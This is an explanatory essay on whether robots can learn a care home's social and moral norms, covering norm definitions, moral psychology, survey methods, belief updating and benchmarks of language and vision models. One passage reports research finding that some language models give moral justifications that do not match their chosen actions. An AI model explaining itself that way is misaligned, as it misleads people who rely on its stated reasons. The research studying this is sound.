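# Whether robots can learn a community's moral norms, and what mental abilities they would need

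## Norms, communities and what it means to learn one

People who live or work together follow many rules they have never written down. These rules differ between groups and change over time, so newcomers have to learn most of them after joining. Robots are now entering health care, education and security work, where people will expect them to follow the same rules. Whether a robot could learn these rules, and what mental abilities it would need, is a question for roboticists, psychologists and philosophers.

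Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, illustrate the problem with the example of a new employee's first day in a care home. The employee has to work out where to walk in the common room without disturbing the residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. No handbook covers these rules, so the employee watches what others do, notices what draws a correction or a disapproving look, and soon behaves much like everyone else. A care robot would have to learn the same things, and more than good manners would depend on it. In a 2014 interview with Brown University, the psychologist Bertram Malle asked people to consider a robot that looks after an ailing mother but has no idea of politeness, respect or autonomy.

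### What makes something a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a certain action in a certain context. The instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand this of each other. The share of people who follow a norm is its prevalence. How strongly they require it of each other is its normative demand, which can range from "suggested" to "required". In the care home, the prevalence of the snack queue is the proportion of residents who line up, and its normative demand shows in how the others react when somebody walks straight to the trolley.

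Prevalence and demand usually rise and fall together, since people tend to do what others insist on. But while a norm is changing, a community sometimes keeps demanding something that fewer and fewer of its members do. A practice can also be very common when demand for it is fairly weak, if people gain enough from it. A newcomer who measured only prevalence, or only demand, would misjudge such cases.

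Breaking a norm often brings a sanction, meaning any response that leaves the violator worse off, from a frown or silence to exclusion. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community may never have needed one to maintain a particular norm. Li and colleagues include them. For their purposes, a norm is a public division of behaviour into the permissible and the impermissible, backed by visible sanctions. The difference hardly affects which rules in the care home count as norms, but it matters a good deal for how a newcomer learns them, because sanctions can't teach a newcomer a rule that nobody breaks.

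Both of Malle's conditions are needed to distinguish norms from other regularities in behaviour. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line at the ice-cream stall. Only standing in line is a norm, because people also expect it of everyone else. Eating ice cream is a widespread preference that nobody insists others share, and collective habits aren't demanded of others either. Other regularities, such as walking upright, result from anatomy. A robot that copied whatever most people did would learn all of these behaviours without being able to tell which ones people would mind it dropping.

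Values also leave more open than norms do. A value such as fairness or dignity applies across many situations and does not name an action. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) studied what residents, caregivers and therapists want from a robot. Residents wanted it to be fair, and one resident thought that fairness to the others meant the robot should leave a therapy session early to help whoever needed it next. Someone else could reasonably think that fairness to the patient meant staying. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, describe a hierarchy with abstract values such as respect at the top, principles such as being polite to the elderly below them, and concrete rules such as not eating with one's fingers at the bottom. A robot given fairness and calm as standing aims would still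 lack concrete rules, such as where to join the queue for snacks.

### Moral norms and conventions

The care home's rules about walking, television and snacks don't look especially moral. Hitting a resident or taking money from her drawer seems wrong in a different way. The best-known attempt to explain this difference comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reviews his work at length.

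In Turiel's test, a child hears a short story in which somebody breaks a rule, and says whether the act was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at another school, in another country or at another time. Finally, the child explains why it was wrong. If the child says the act is wrong whatever the authorities say and wherever it happens, Turiel classes the judgement as moral and expects the explanation to mention harm, injustice or somebody's rights. If the child says the wrongness depends on the authority and the place, he classes the judgement as conventional and expects the explanation to mention things like custom, social order or the risk of punishment. In many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, the answers closely matched his predictions. Children gave the moral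 pattern of answers for hitting and stealing, and the conventional pattern for chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name. Most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday.

These were familiar offences, chosen so that children could understand them, and the pattern has been less consistent elsewhere. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, with residents of a middle-class Chicago district. The Americans saw nothing wrong in a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indian participants thought it a serious offence and judged it according to the moral pattern, although it appears to hurt nobody. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants did see a harm, because they believed that fish would excite the widow's sexual appetite, offend her husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. Jonathan Haidt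 then used stories that he meant to be offensive but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it, and asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. Participants in Recife, Brazil, moralised such acts more than participants in Philadelphia did, and social class made more difference than the city. But Haidt asked about punishment and left out the question about authority, so his version does not quite test Turiel's claim. Two later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and still found many acts that people called harmless but judged according to the moral pattern.

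The criteria of authority and place also face contrary evidence. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) read seven stories of serious wrongdoing, including theft, wife-beating and rape, to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. On Turiel's account, distance in time or space should not affect judgements of such acts. In all seven societies, people rated the acts less bad when they had happened long ago or far away. In four societies, they also did so when a local authority had declared the act "not bad", and the other three showed weaker tendencies in the same direction. These results count against Turiel's account, though less than they may seem to. People who rate an act "less bad" on a five-point scale may still think it wrong, and the researchers gave everyone the three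 variations in the same order, which may have encouraged people to adjust their answer each time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Turiel's criteria pick out a real psychological kind and whether his definition of morality holds across cultures. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, place norms on a continuum rather than drawing a sharp line between moral and conventional ones. Social conventions that regulate one particular behaviour are at one end, and norms that belong to a hierarchy of principles and values are at the other. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, surveys work that has led many researchers to conclude that moral judgement is not a distinctive kind of judgement.

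Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, show something similar. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, gave 14 of them pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse by some standard, and located the internal components that shift a model's moral verdict. The same components had a similar influence when the standard was etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Yet when asked which standard a pair involved, the models ranked the right one first 81 to 92% of the time. So these models can tell a moral offence from a rude one while judging both with largely the same components. The models were fairly small, and the finding does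 not settle how people do this, but it shows that a system can sort norms into kinds without having a separate faculty for the moral ones.

For a robot, the dispute matters mainly because it concerns how much authority a community's practice has. If the snack queue is a convention, what the residents do and demand settles the matter, and a robot that has learned their practice has learned all there is to know about it. If hitting people is wrong whatever anyone says, a community's practice is at best evidence about what is wrong. Malle's definition is neutral on this point. It covers both the queue and the ban on hitting, and it would also cover a cruel rule if enough people followed it and demanded it of each other.

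### Three different achievements

The question of whether robots can learn moral norms conflates three achievements: behaving as a norm requires, behaving that way because it is the norm, and being a moral agent. A care robot that waits its turn at the snack trolley behaves as the norm requires, but it might do so because the residents expect it to or only because its navigation software steers around people. Even if it waits because the residents expect it to, it may not be a moral agent that anyone could rightly blame for pushing in.

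An agent's conduct is evidence that it behaves as a norm requires only if the situation gives it some reason to do otherwise. The robot with the cautious navigation software will look polite in a crowded room but will cut in as soon as a gap opens. Li and colleagues guard against this by building every test episode so that the shortest route to the goal breaks the hidden norm, and by counting a full success only when the agent finishes its task without a violation. They also run a comparison in which they tell a language model the norm. An agent that fails there has trouble following the norm, whether or not it could have learned it.

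Evidence that an agent acts *because* something is the norm is harder to get. By the standard of Malle and colleagues, the agent must know that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other, and must try to follow it for that reason. One test is to see what happens when the norm disappears. If the residents stopped queuing and no longer minded who went first, a robot that queued because of the norm would stop too, while one with a fixed routine would carry on. Malle and colleagues complained in 2019 that most learning methods produced only conforming behaviour, in machines that could not express what they had learned or notice that two norms conflicted. They allowed for a few exceptions, and language models have since made it much easier for machines to express what they have learned. The agents in *NormGym* write down in ordinary words what they take the rule to be and how confident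 they are.

However, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* (2026) reports that 13 language models nearly always justified their choices in the terms of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt, and that some chose actions that did not match their justifications. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) relates this concern to what Haas and colleagues named the "facsimile problem", which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. Examining a model's internals provides some evidence about that process. When Liga and colleagues removed the output of the components they had found, the models lost a fifth to a quarter of their preference for the better phrase. This shows that the components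 contribute to the verdict, but not yet that a norm was the model's reason.

Acting from a norm can differ from acting from a moral reason. One care worker may never shout at residents because the home forbids it, while another never shouts because it frightens them. Research on language models tends to focus on the second kind of reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts moral performance, producing acceptable outputs, with moral competence, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. The term "moral competence" is not used consistently, though. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which appears to be a weaker requirement.

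A moral agent can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses roughly this definition and concludes that current language models lack moral competence in any sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Test scores are only indirect evidence of whether a machine is a moral agent. The answer depends largely on a philosophical argument about what agency requires, and then on evidence that the machine meets those requirements. Malle and Scheutz report that people readily blame a robot that breaks a norm, but this doesn't settle whether the robot deserves blame.

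### The parts of moral competence

A robot that only avoided breaking rules would still be a strange colleague. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, proposed that human moral competence has four broad components, each of which a designer might try to reproduce:

- a system of norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them;
- moral cognition and affect, meaning the ability to recognise and judge violations and the feelings that go with doing so;
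- moral decision making and action;
- moral communication, such as justifying what one did, or apologising for it.

Their 2015 version made vocabulary a separate component. A later version, in *Learning How to Behave*, has two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgement, action and communication), and no longer includes feeling.

The divisions matter because a learner can have some of the parts without the others. Young children notice many violations but still find it hard to work norms into their own plans. Judgement also takes more than checking an act against a rule. In one of the 2015 examples, Sharon leaves a shop with a T-shirt she has not paid for. She may have stolen it because she was homeless and needed a shirt, or she may have forgotten to take it off in the fitting room, in which case she broke the same rule by accident and deserves much less blame. A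 robot that could detect only the unpaid T-shirt would treat the two cases alike.

Malle and Scheutz distinguish moral competence, in their sense, from moral agency, and maintain that a machine can have some components of moral competence without having all of them. They mean their framework to describe what ordinary people expect of one another, and do not claim to say what "true" moral competence is. The framework is therefore useful as a list of components to build and test, but it does not establish that a robot lacking one of them would fail in a care home.

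Other proposals concern the underlying abilities a robot would need. One is normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them and adjust one's own conduct. Another combines causal reasoning, counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened had someone acted differently, and the ability to infer other people's goals. A third is moral emotions, such as guilt, shame, empathy and indignation, or machine states that play the same role in behaviour whether or not the machine feels anything. The last is sensitivity to group pressure to judge or act as others do.

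## Finding out a community's norms and storing them in a robot

A robot with all of these abilities would still need some norms to start from. A care home wouldn't want a robot that had to learn by trial and error not to take food off residents' plates, so designers try to collect an initial set of norms before the robot arrives. They can ask people or use an AI model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images. Either way, they have to choose a format for the norms, and the format limits what the robot can later compare, explain or correct.

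### Asking people what one does here

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies that used pictures of places, because a place's rules are hard to list from memory and a picture helps. In the listing study, 100 online participants each looked at four of eight pictures, which included a library, a boardroom, a cave and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is "allowed", "not allowed" or "supposed" to do there, and each participant answered only one of these questions. In the recognition study, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each, seven that participants had listed most often for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes.

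The two studies give quite different impressions of how much people agree. When asked what is allowed in a library, 84% of participants listed reading and 68% studying, but only 32% listed using the computers. When the researchers instead showed people the seven most common library actions and asked whether each was allowed, 99% of the answers were yes. A low count in a listing study therefore often means that a norm is slow to come to mind. A designer who kept only the norms that half the participants listed would discard many that nearly everyone accepts.

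The lists also differed sharply between scenes. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle compared the seven most common prescriptions for each of the eight scenes and found that 95% came up for only one scene. For permissions, the figure was 84%. Malle and colleagues cite the 95% figure in their 2019 paper as evidence that norms are specific to contexts. They add that the eight most common prescriptions or prohibitions for a scene had prevalence rates from 94% to 21%. These rates measure how many participants stated a norm, which only indirectly indicates how many people follow it.

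It is easy to read too much into the 95%, because the scenes were as different as a cave and a boardroom. Eight scenes from the same care home would surely overlap more. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) counted the ten most common norms per scene among 80 participants and found that 87.5% of prescriptions were unique to one scene, but only 46% of prohibitions. In their recognition study, 100 participants accepted over 90% of a scene's own prescriptions and about half of those borrowed from other scenes. So the norms that hold in different scenes overlap a good deal, even though the norms that come to mind depend heavily on the scene. Listing studies will probably also miss norms that are too obvious to mention, such as the rule against hitting a librarian.

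Prohibitions are generally harder to collect than prescriptions. Participants listed about 1.5 fewer of them per scene, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. They also accepted a scene's own prohibitions only slightly more often than those taken from other scenes, roughly 80% of the time against 70%. This is a problem for designers because prohibitions cover many of the worst things a robot could do.

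Malle and colleagues make such studies the first stage of a general method for teaching robots. The designer first specifies the community, the robot's role in it (for example, a nurse's assistant on a hospital ward) and the contexts in which it will work. People then list the norms they associate with pictures of those contexts, and research assistants merge answers that differ only in wording, such as "read" and "read a book". A recognition study shows which of these norms people accept when asked directly, and questions with graded wording can measure how strongly they demand each one. Training materials, hospital manuals and interviews fill some of the gaps. The researchers call the result a Starting Norm Base and do not expect it to be complete, because people correct the robot's proposed actions in later stages. In 2020 the method was still a plan that had not been fully tested. The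 participants so far had been online workers looking at photographs of places they might never have visited, so a care home would have to put the same questions to its own residents and staff.

### What a stored norm contains

In the 2020 format, Malle and colleagues write a norm as N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩, where S is the community, C the context, A the action, D the type of norm, f its strength and P its prevalence. For a care home's rule about knocking, S might be the staff and residents, C the corridor outside a resident's room, and A knocking before entry. D_f would be a strong prescription, and P would be close to 100%.

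The type of norm matters because prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions affect a robot's planning differently. A prescription gives the robot a goal, and the strength of the demand sets the goal's priority. A prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal if some step or consequence on the way is forbidden. A permission lets it keep its current goal. Checking every possible plan against every prohibition would soon overwhelm the robot, because there are endless things one must not do. In 2019 Malle and colleagues suggested that it plan mainly from the prescriptions for its present context, which are few, and ask a person whenever a requested goal is not among them. This keeps the computation small, but the robot still needs prohibitions because it can pursue a proper goal by improper means, such as fetching a blanket for one resident from another resident's bed.

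Malle and colleagues mention a way to tie a rule to its context in logic, which is to apply "required" directly to the pair of action and context, written D(A, C). A more obvious way is an if-then statement, "if the robot is in context C, then action A is required." But in standard logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if I am in the library, shouting is required" would be true for a robot standing in the garden. D(A, C) avoids this problem because the robot being somewhere else implies nothing about shouting in libraries.

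The 2019 format represents a norm's strength by giving D a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. The 2020 paper uses a scale from −1 to +1 with permission at zero, which carries the same information. Ordinary language also has grades of strength. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ordered expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" from weak to strong. A designer can use these words to ask people about strength and store the answers as numbers, which the robot can turn back into words when it has to explain itself.

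How to store uncertainty is less settled. One proposal that Malle and colleagues describe in 2019 puts an interval around the estimate of demand and treats its width as the norm's prevalence. This avoids storing a separate number for prevalence, but it merges prevalence with the robot's uncertainty, which a newcomer needs to keep apart. Suppose everyone in the home insists that visitors sign the register, and everyone knows that half of the visitors don't. The robot could be quite certain of both facts, but the interval would be as wide as if it had hardly any evidence. The 2020 format avoids this problem by storing prevalence separately from demand and allowing an interval for each.

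A collection of norms also needs some organisation. Malle and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people store norms as a network, with a core of strong or widely shared norms and a periphery of weaker ones. In a robot's version, each node would be an instruction with its level of demand, and each link would record how likely two norms are to come up together in the same context. The evidence for the core is that people list more widely shared norms earlier. In the library lists, studying and reading came up in about second place on average, and being quiet between seventh and eighth. Little else is known about how human norm networks are arranged. The Starting Norm Base of 2020 is a simpler, three-dimensional table of contexts, actions and strengths. Each slice holds all the norms for one context, and most cells are empty because most actions are irrelevant there. Such a table is easy to fill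 from survey answers, but it has no links from which a robot could infer that people who whisper in a place probably also silence their phones there.

### Weighing informants who disagree

People asked about norms contradict one another, and some are unsure. Sarathy and colleagues handle this with Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. It differs from ordinary probability mainly by letting some of the evidence's weight stay unassigned, which amounts to "don't know", instead of dividing it all between a claim and its opposite.

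The theory gives each claim two numbers. *Belief* is the total weight of the evidence that supports the claim. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so it measures how much of the evidence is compatible with the claim. Together they form an interval. A robot with no evidence about knocking would have the interval [0, 1], and one with plentiful but evenly divided evidence would have something close to [0.5, 0.5], whereas a single probability of 0.5 could represent either case.

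Suppose the robot asks three people whether staff are required to knock before entering a resident's room. An experienced nurse says yes, and the robot gives her answer a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.4 unassigned. A caregiver also says yes, with a weight of 0.5. The answers fail to support "required" only if both are uninformative, which has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Belief in "required" is therefore 0.8. Plausibility is still 1 because nobody has yet supported the opposite.

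Then a temporary worker says that knocking is not required, and the robot gives this answer a weight of 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of the earlier result by each part of the new evidence:

| | "Not required" (0.3) | Unassigned (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **"Required" (0.8)** | contradiction: 0.24 | "required": 0.56 |
| **Unassigned (0.2)** | "not required": 0.06 | unassigned: 0.14 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.24 and divides what remains by 0.76, so the total is again 1. Belief in "required" becomes 0.56 / 0.76, or about 0.74. Belief in "not required" becomes 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08, which makes the plausibility of "required" about 0.92. The robot should still expect to have to knock, and the interval from 0.74 to 0.92 reflects both the dissent and the remaining ignorance.

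This calculation assumes that the informants are independent. If the nurse trained the caregiver, their two answers are one piece of evidence, and a belief of 0.80 is too high. Norm learning faces a more serious problem when there are many informants. In the recognition study, 42% of participants thought talking was permitted in the library. If 42 people out of 100 said yes and 58 said no, each with a weight of 0.5, Dempster's rule would put more than 0.999 of the belief on "not permitted". The rule assumes that the question has one right answer, so belief soon concentrates on the majority's answer. This makes the rule unsuitable for a robot that needs to know how divided a community is.

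Sarathy and colleagues therefore use a later updating method. After each participant, their algorithm replaces the old belief with a weighted average of that belief and what the participant's answers imply, and it updates plausibility the same way. The averages stay near the community's actual level of agreement. For talking in the library, a simulated agent ended with an interval of 0.27 to 0.64, which includes the true figure of 0.42 and reflects a real split. The researchers tested the method only on permissions, using survey answers in place of observed behaviour.

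### Recognising which norms apply

A stored norm is useful only if the robot retrieves it at the right moment. Malle and colleagues describe two accounts of how this could work, both explored earlier in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*. On one account, the agent gathers enough features of its surroundings to identify the context, such as mealtime in the dining room, and then activates all the norms for that context. On the other, individual features activate individual norms. For example, a closed door activates the norm of knocking, and somebody else's phone activates the norm of not touching it. The agent doesn't need to identify the context, because the right features tend to occur together.

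Psychologists have found effects that seem to fit each account. Litter on the floor brings to mind the norm against littering, apparently through a single feature, and the sight of a library brings to mind being quiet. But a library is full of features that could each prompt quiet, and in 2019 Malle and colleagues considered it unknown how people bring norms to mind. The two processes could also work together. A few salient objects might activate a few norms, and because norms are fairly specific to contexts, the agent could use them to narrow down where it is and what to look for next.

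The accounts lead to different mistakes in a robot. A robot that classifies the whole scene will apply a complete set of wrong norms if it mistakes a memorial gathering in the dining room for lunch. A robot that reacts to individual features might respond to the flowers and the silence, but the tables and cutlery would also prompt it to serve food. The 2020 design first classifies scenes into a dozen or so broad contexts, then divides those into narrower ones. For example, "be quiet" applies in a patient's room until the patient asks a question, which puts the robot in a variant of that context where it should answer.

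Sarathy and colleagues simulated how poor recognition of context affects learning. Two agents moved from a library into a boardroom while receiving the survey answers for each place. One agent always knew where it was, and the other was unsure near the doorway. The unsure agent attributed some of the boardroom evidence to the library, so its interval for talking being permitted in the library was 0.57 to 0.78, well above the true 42%. This interval was also narrower than the other agent's because the unsure agent had counted more evidence. It also reached a conclusion about drinking in the library, although there was no library evidence about drinking. A robot that mistakes its context can therefore become more confident in a wrong conclusion, and the interval will not show the mistake.

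### Language and vision models as a source of norms

When Malle and colleagues set out these requirements, they thought artificial agents could not yet understand scenes in such detail. They also expected scientists to identify the starting norms one role and one community at a time. Models trained on text and images have since changed both expectations somewhat.

The first large collections still relied on people. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains about 155,000 situational norms for settings such as restaurants, buses and hospitals. An early language model suggested roles and behaviours for each setting, and annotators supplied the circumstances in which a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. A small change in circumstances can reverse the label. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista on duty. The researchers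 trained three small classifiers on the collection, and the best one labelled unseen combinations of behaviour and circumstances correctly about 75% of the time.

That accuracy should be considered together with the quality of the labels. Outside evaluators checked a sample of the annotators' own entries and judged only 55% fully correct, partly because people with different backgrounds expect different things. For example, one annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, but another marked it as unexpected. The label "expected" covers both behaviour that duty requires and behaviour that is merely very likely, so a robot that relied on *NormBank* alone would have trouble telling norms from habits.

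Current models can answer questions about ordinary conduct without such a collection. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared the errors of language models and individual people on the same everyday scenarios, and the models did better than nearly all of the people. A language model has learned from the writing of a great many people, while one person's sense of what others find appropriate is skewed by their own circle.

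Models have done less well on tests that require them to interpret a scene. For *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short first-person videos. The model must choose the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the best action is to get to dry ground first and help from there. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always picking the same option would have scored about 25%. In a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers attributed over 70% of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the video.

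*EgoNormia* probably overstates the gap between people and models. The researchers removed questions that models could answer without seeing the video and had two people check every answer, which makes the test harder for models and easier for people. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025. The larger limitation is that the models were asked directly what would be most appropriate, but a robot doing a task such as carrying a tray across a room won't be asked that each time.

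In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow social norms that their instructions do not mention. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a model sees a first-person view, receives an ordinary goal and has to write a plan of action. Evidence for the norm is in view, and the model can reach every goal either by following the norm or by breaking it, for instance by using the crosswalk or by cutting across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the researchers added a broad hint, such as "traffic rules", and to 63.8% when they stated the rule. Without a hint, the models almost never kept out of private rooms or washed the dishes they had used. When told the rule, they kept out of private rooms in 71.3% of trials.

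To find out what was missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from *NormBank* | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small trained model wrote from the image | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| A person's description of the relevant objects and people | 67.5% | 67.1% |
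| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% |

More general norms made almost no difference. A description of the scene that mentioned no norm helped nearly as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is picking out the relevant visual evidence, rather than access to general norms. That seems right, but a person who knew which details were relevant wrote the descriptions, and noting that "the mug on the table belongs to someone else" is already a good part of recognising a norm. Also, nobody checked whether the five norms from *NormBank* suited the scene.

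In *EgoNormia*, by contrast, the errors lay in reasoning about norms, and retrieval did help. Five similar examples raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%. But those examples came from comparable scenes, and the model was explicitly asked what was appropriate. The models in *NormAct* had to detect without prompting that a norm was relevant. Together, the results suggest that models store many familiar norms but often fail to activate the right one, which is the problem Malle and colleagues identified before such models existed.

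### Familiar norms and local ones

Even with better activation, a robot would lack many of the norms of a particular care home. A pretrained model can predict that people generally dislike having the television channel changed without warning, but not that in this home the person who sat down first decides, or that football supporters choose on Thursday evenings. Nobody wrote these rules down, so they are not in the training data, and a model that accurately predicts the average opinion may be confidently wrong about a community that departs from it. The collections also have narrower origins than their size suggests, since the annotators of both *NormBank* and *EgoNormia* all lived in the United States. Ziems and colleagues also had no data on how quickly their norms would go out of date. When Li and colleagues tested agents on norms that the agents had to discover for themselves, Claude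 Opus 5 completed at most 55% of episodes without a violation, compared with about 90% for a language model that had been given the norm.

In 2019 Malle and colleagues argued that a robot should start with some norms and keep learning more. They reasoned that a newcomer that only watches will learn too little about rules that nobody breaks, which is still true. A pretrained model can now easily supply many of the general norms, so a designer's survey of residents and staff is probably most useful for questions that every home answers differently, such as who may change the channel.

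## Teaching robots norms by instruction, example and correction

A survey will miss some of the care home's rules, and others will change after the robot arrives, so residents and staff will have to teach it as it works. Someone who wants the robot to leave the television alone on Thursday evenings can tell it the rule, give it examples of when it may change the channel, or correct it when it picks up the remote control.

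Of the three methods, instruction conveys the most at once. Malle and colleagues (2019) note that "Everybody here is making a donation" indicates how prevalent a norm is, and that the speaker's choice of words can indicate how strongly people demand it. But people seldom state norms outright, and when they do, they are often in a hurry. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick this mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. A person understands all of this without effort, but a robot needs a place to store each part and a way to learn from it.

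### Teaching a robot who owns what

Tan and colleagues built a system that does this for ownership and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. It has three stores:

- a graph that links objects to people, with a probability on each link that this person owns this object;
- a list of permissions for particular objects, such as "do not throw away this wallet";
- a set of general rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns.

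The probabilities that each person owns an object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own it together. The rules consist of predicates, simple conditions that are true or false of an object, such as having an owner, being red or lying in a certain area. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule against throwing away owned objects applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75, and the robot leaves the wallet alone if this exceeds a threshold the user has set. The robot may do anything that no rule or permission forbids.

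The robot can learn a rule from a person stating it once. The system assumes that speakers may leave out details but won't add needless ones. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but almost never means everybody's stuff. So the system may narrow a stated rule but never broadens it. It compares each new rule with the permissions it already has, and if the rule would forbid something people have allowed, it adds conditions until the conflict disappears.

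The robot can also work out a rule from examples. When somebody forbids an action on one object, the system starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then tries adding conditions to find a rule that covers the new example and as few permitted objects as possible. When somebody allows an action that a rule forbids, the system adds an exception to the rule. In a video demonstration, a user forbade Baxter to pick up three owned blocks and allowed it to pick up one unowned block. Baxter then refused to pick up another owned block that nobody had mentioned.

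Corrections can also change the robot's beliefs about who owns what. Suppose it knows only the rule against throwing away owned objects and finds a mug that it thinks is Casey's with a probability of 0.3 and Blake's with a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the rule forbids throwing the mug away with a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Now somebody says that the robot must not throw it away. Bayes' rule gives

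P(Casey's | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Casey's) × P(Casey's) / P(forbidden) = 1 × 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68.

The probability that it is Blake's rises to about 0.45 in the same way. Nobody has mentioned an owner, but the robot now has good reason to think there is one. If another rule, such as one against throwing away glass, already explained the prohibition, P(forbidden) would be close to 1 and the robot's beliefs about ownership would hardly change.

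An unexpected prohibition therefore means either that the object has an owner after all or that there is a rule the robot has not learned. Tan and colleagues would have liked to weigh the two explanations together, but they had no principled way to say in advance how likely each possible rule was, so they used a rule of thumb. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about ownership. A robot whose rules have rarely conflicted with these permissions will thus tend to conclude wrongly that an object has an owner when it meets the first case of a new rule.

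The numerical tests took place in simulation, with 20 coloured blocks and three people who owned five blocks each. The system had to discover three rules from permissions for individual blocks: don't throw away owned blocks, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red ones. Its accuracy in predicting what was permissible depended on how many permissions it received and on whether it knew the owners:

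| Share of permissions given | Owners known | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Always assuming that an action is allowed would have scored 58.3%. The result in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because with so few examples the system often found rules that fitted the data but differed considerably from the real ones. In a test where the system was corrected after each error, its task was to throw away all the blocks it was allowed to. It made 6.32 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that ignored norms. When the task was to collect the blocks instead, it made 6.30, compared with 8.75. It therefore needed roughly one correction for every three objects. That is fast for a learner that starts with no norms, but it would frustrate people in a care home.

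Baxter appeared only in the video. After a user called out "No Baxter, that's mine!", it stopped and also left the other red objects alone, because it had correctly guessed that they were hers too. It later refused a second person's request to throw away one of her things. But when he claimed to be the object's sole owner, Baxter accepted his claim and threw the object away. The system cannot judge whether a claim is honest, and it cannot represent borrowing, conflicts between rules, or norms that apply to anyone but itself. Its rules also have no measure of normative demand, so it treats throwing away a cherished photograph the same as throwing away an unopened can of soda.

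The robot's vocabulary also limits what people can teach it. It could learn "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it" only if a designer had given it a predicate for being in use. Malle and colleagues see this as a general weakness of instruction, since a spoken rule always leaves part of the context and the action unspecified. For example, a robot that has learned to knock before entering must still work out which doors the rule applies to and how loudly to knock.

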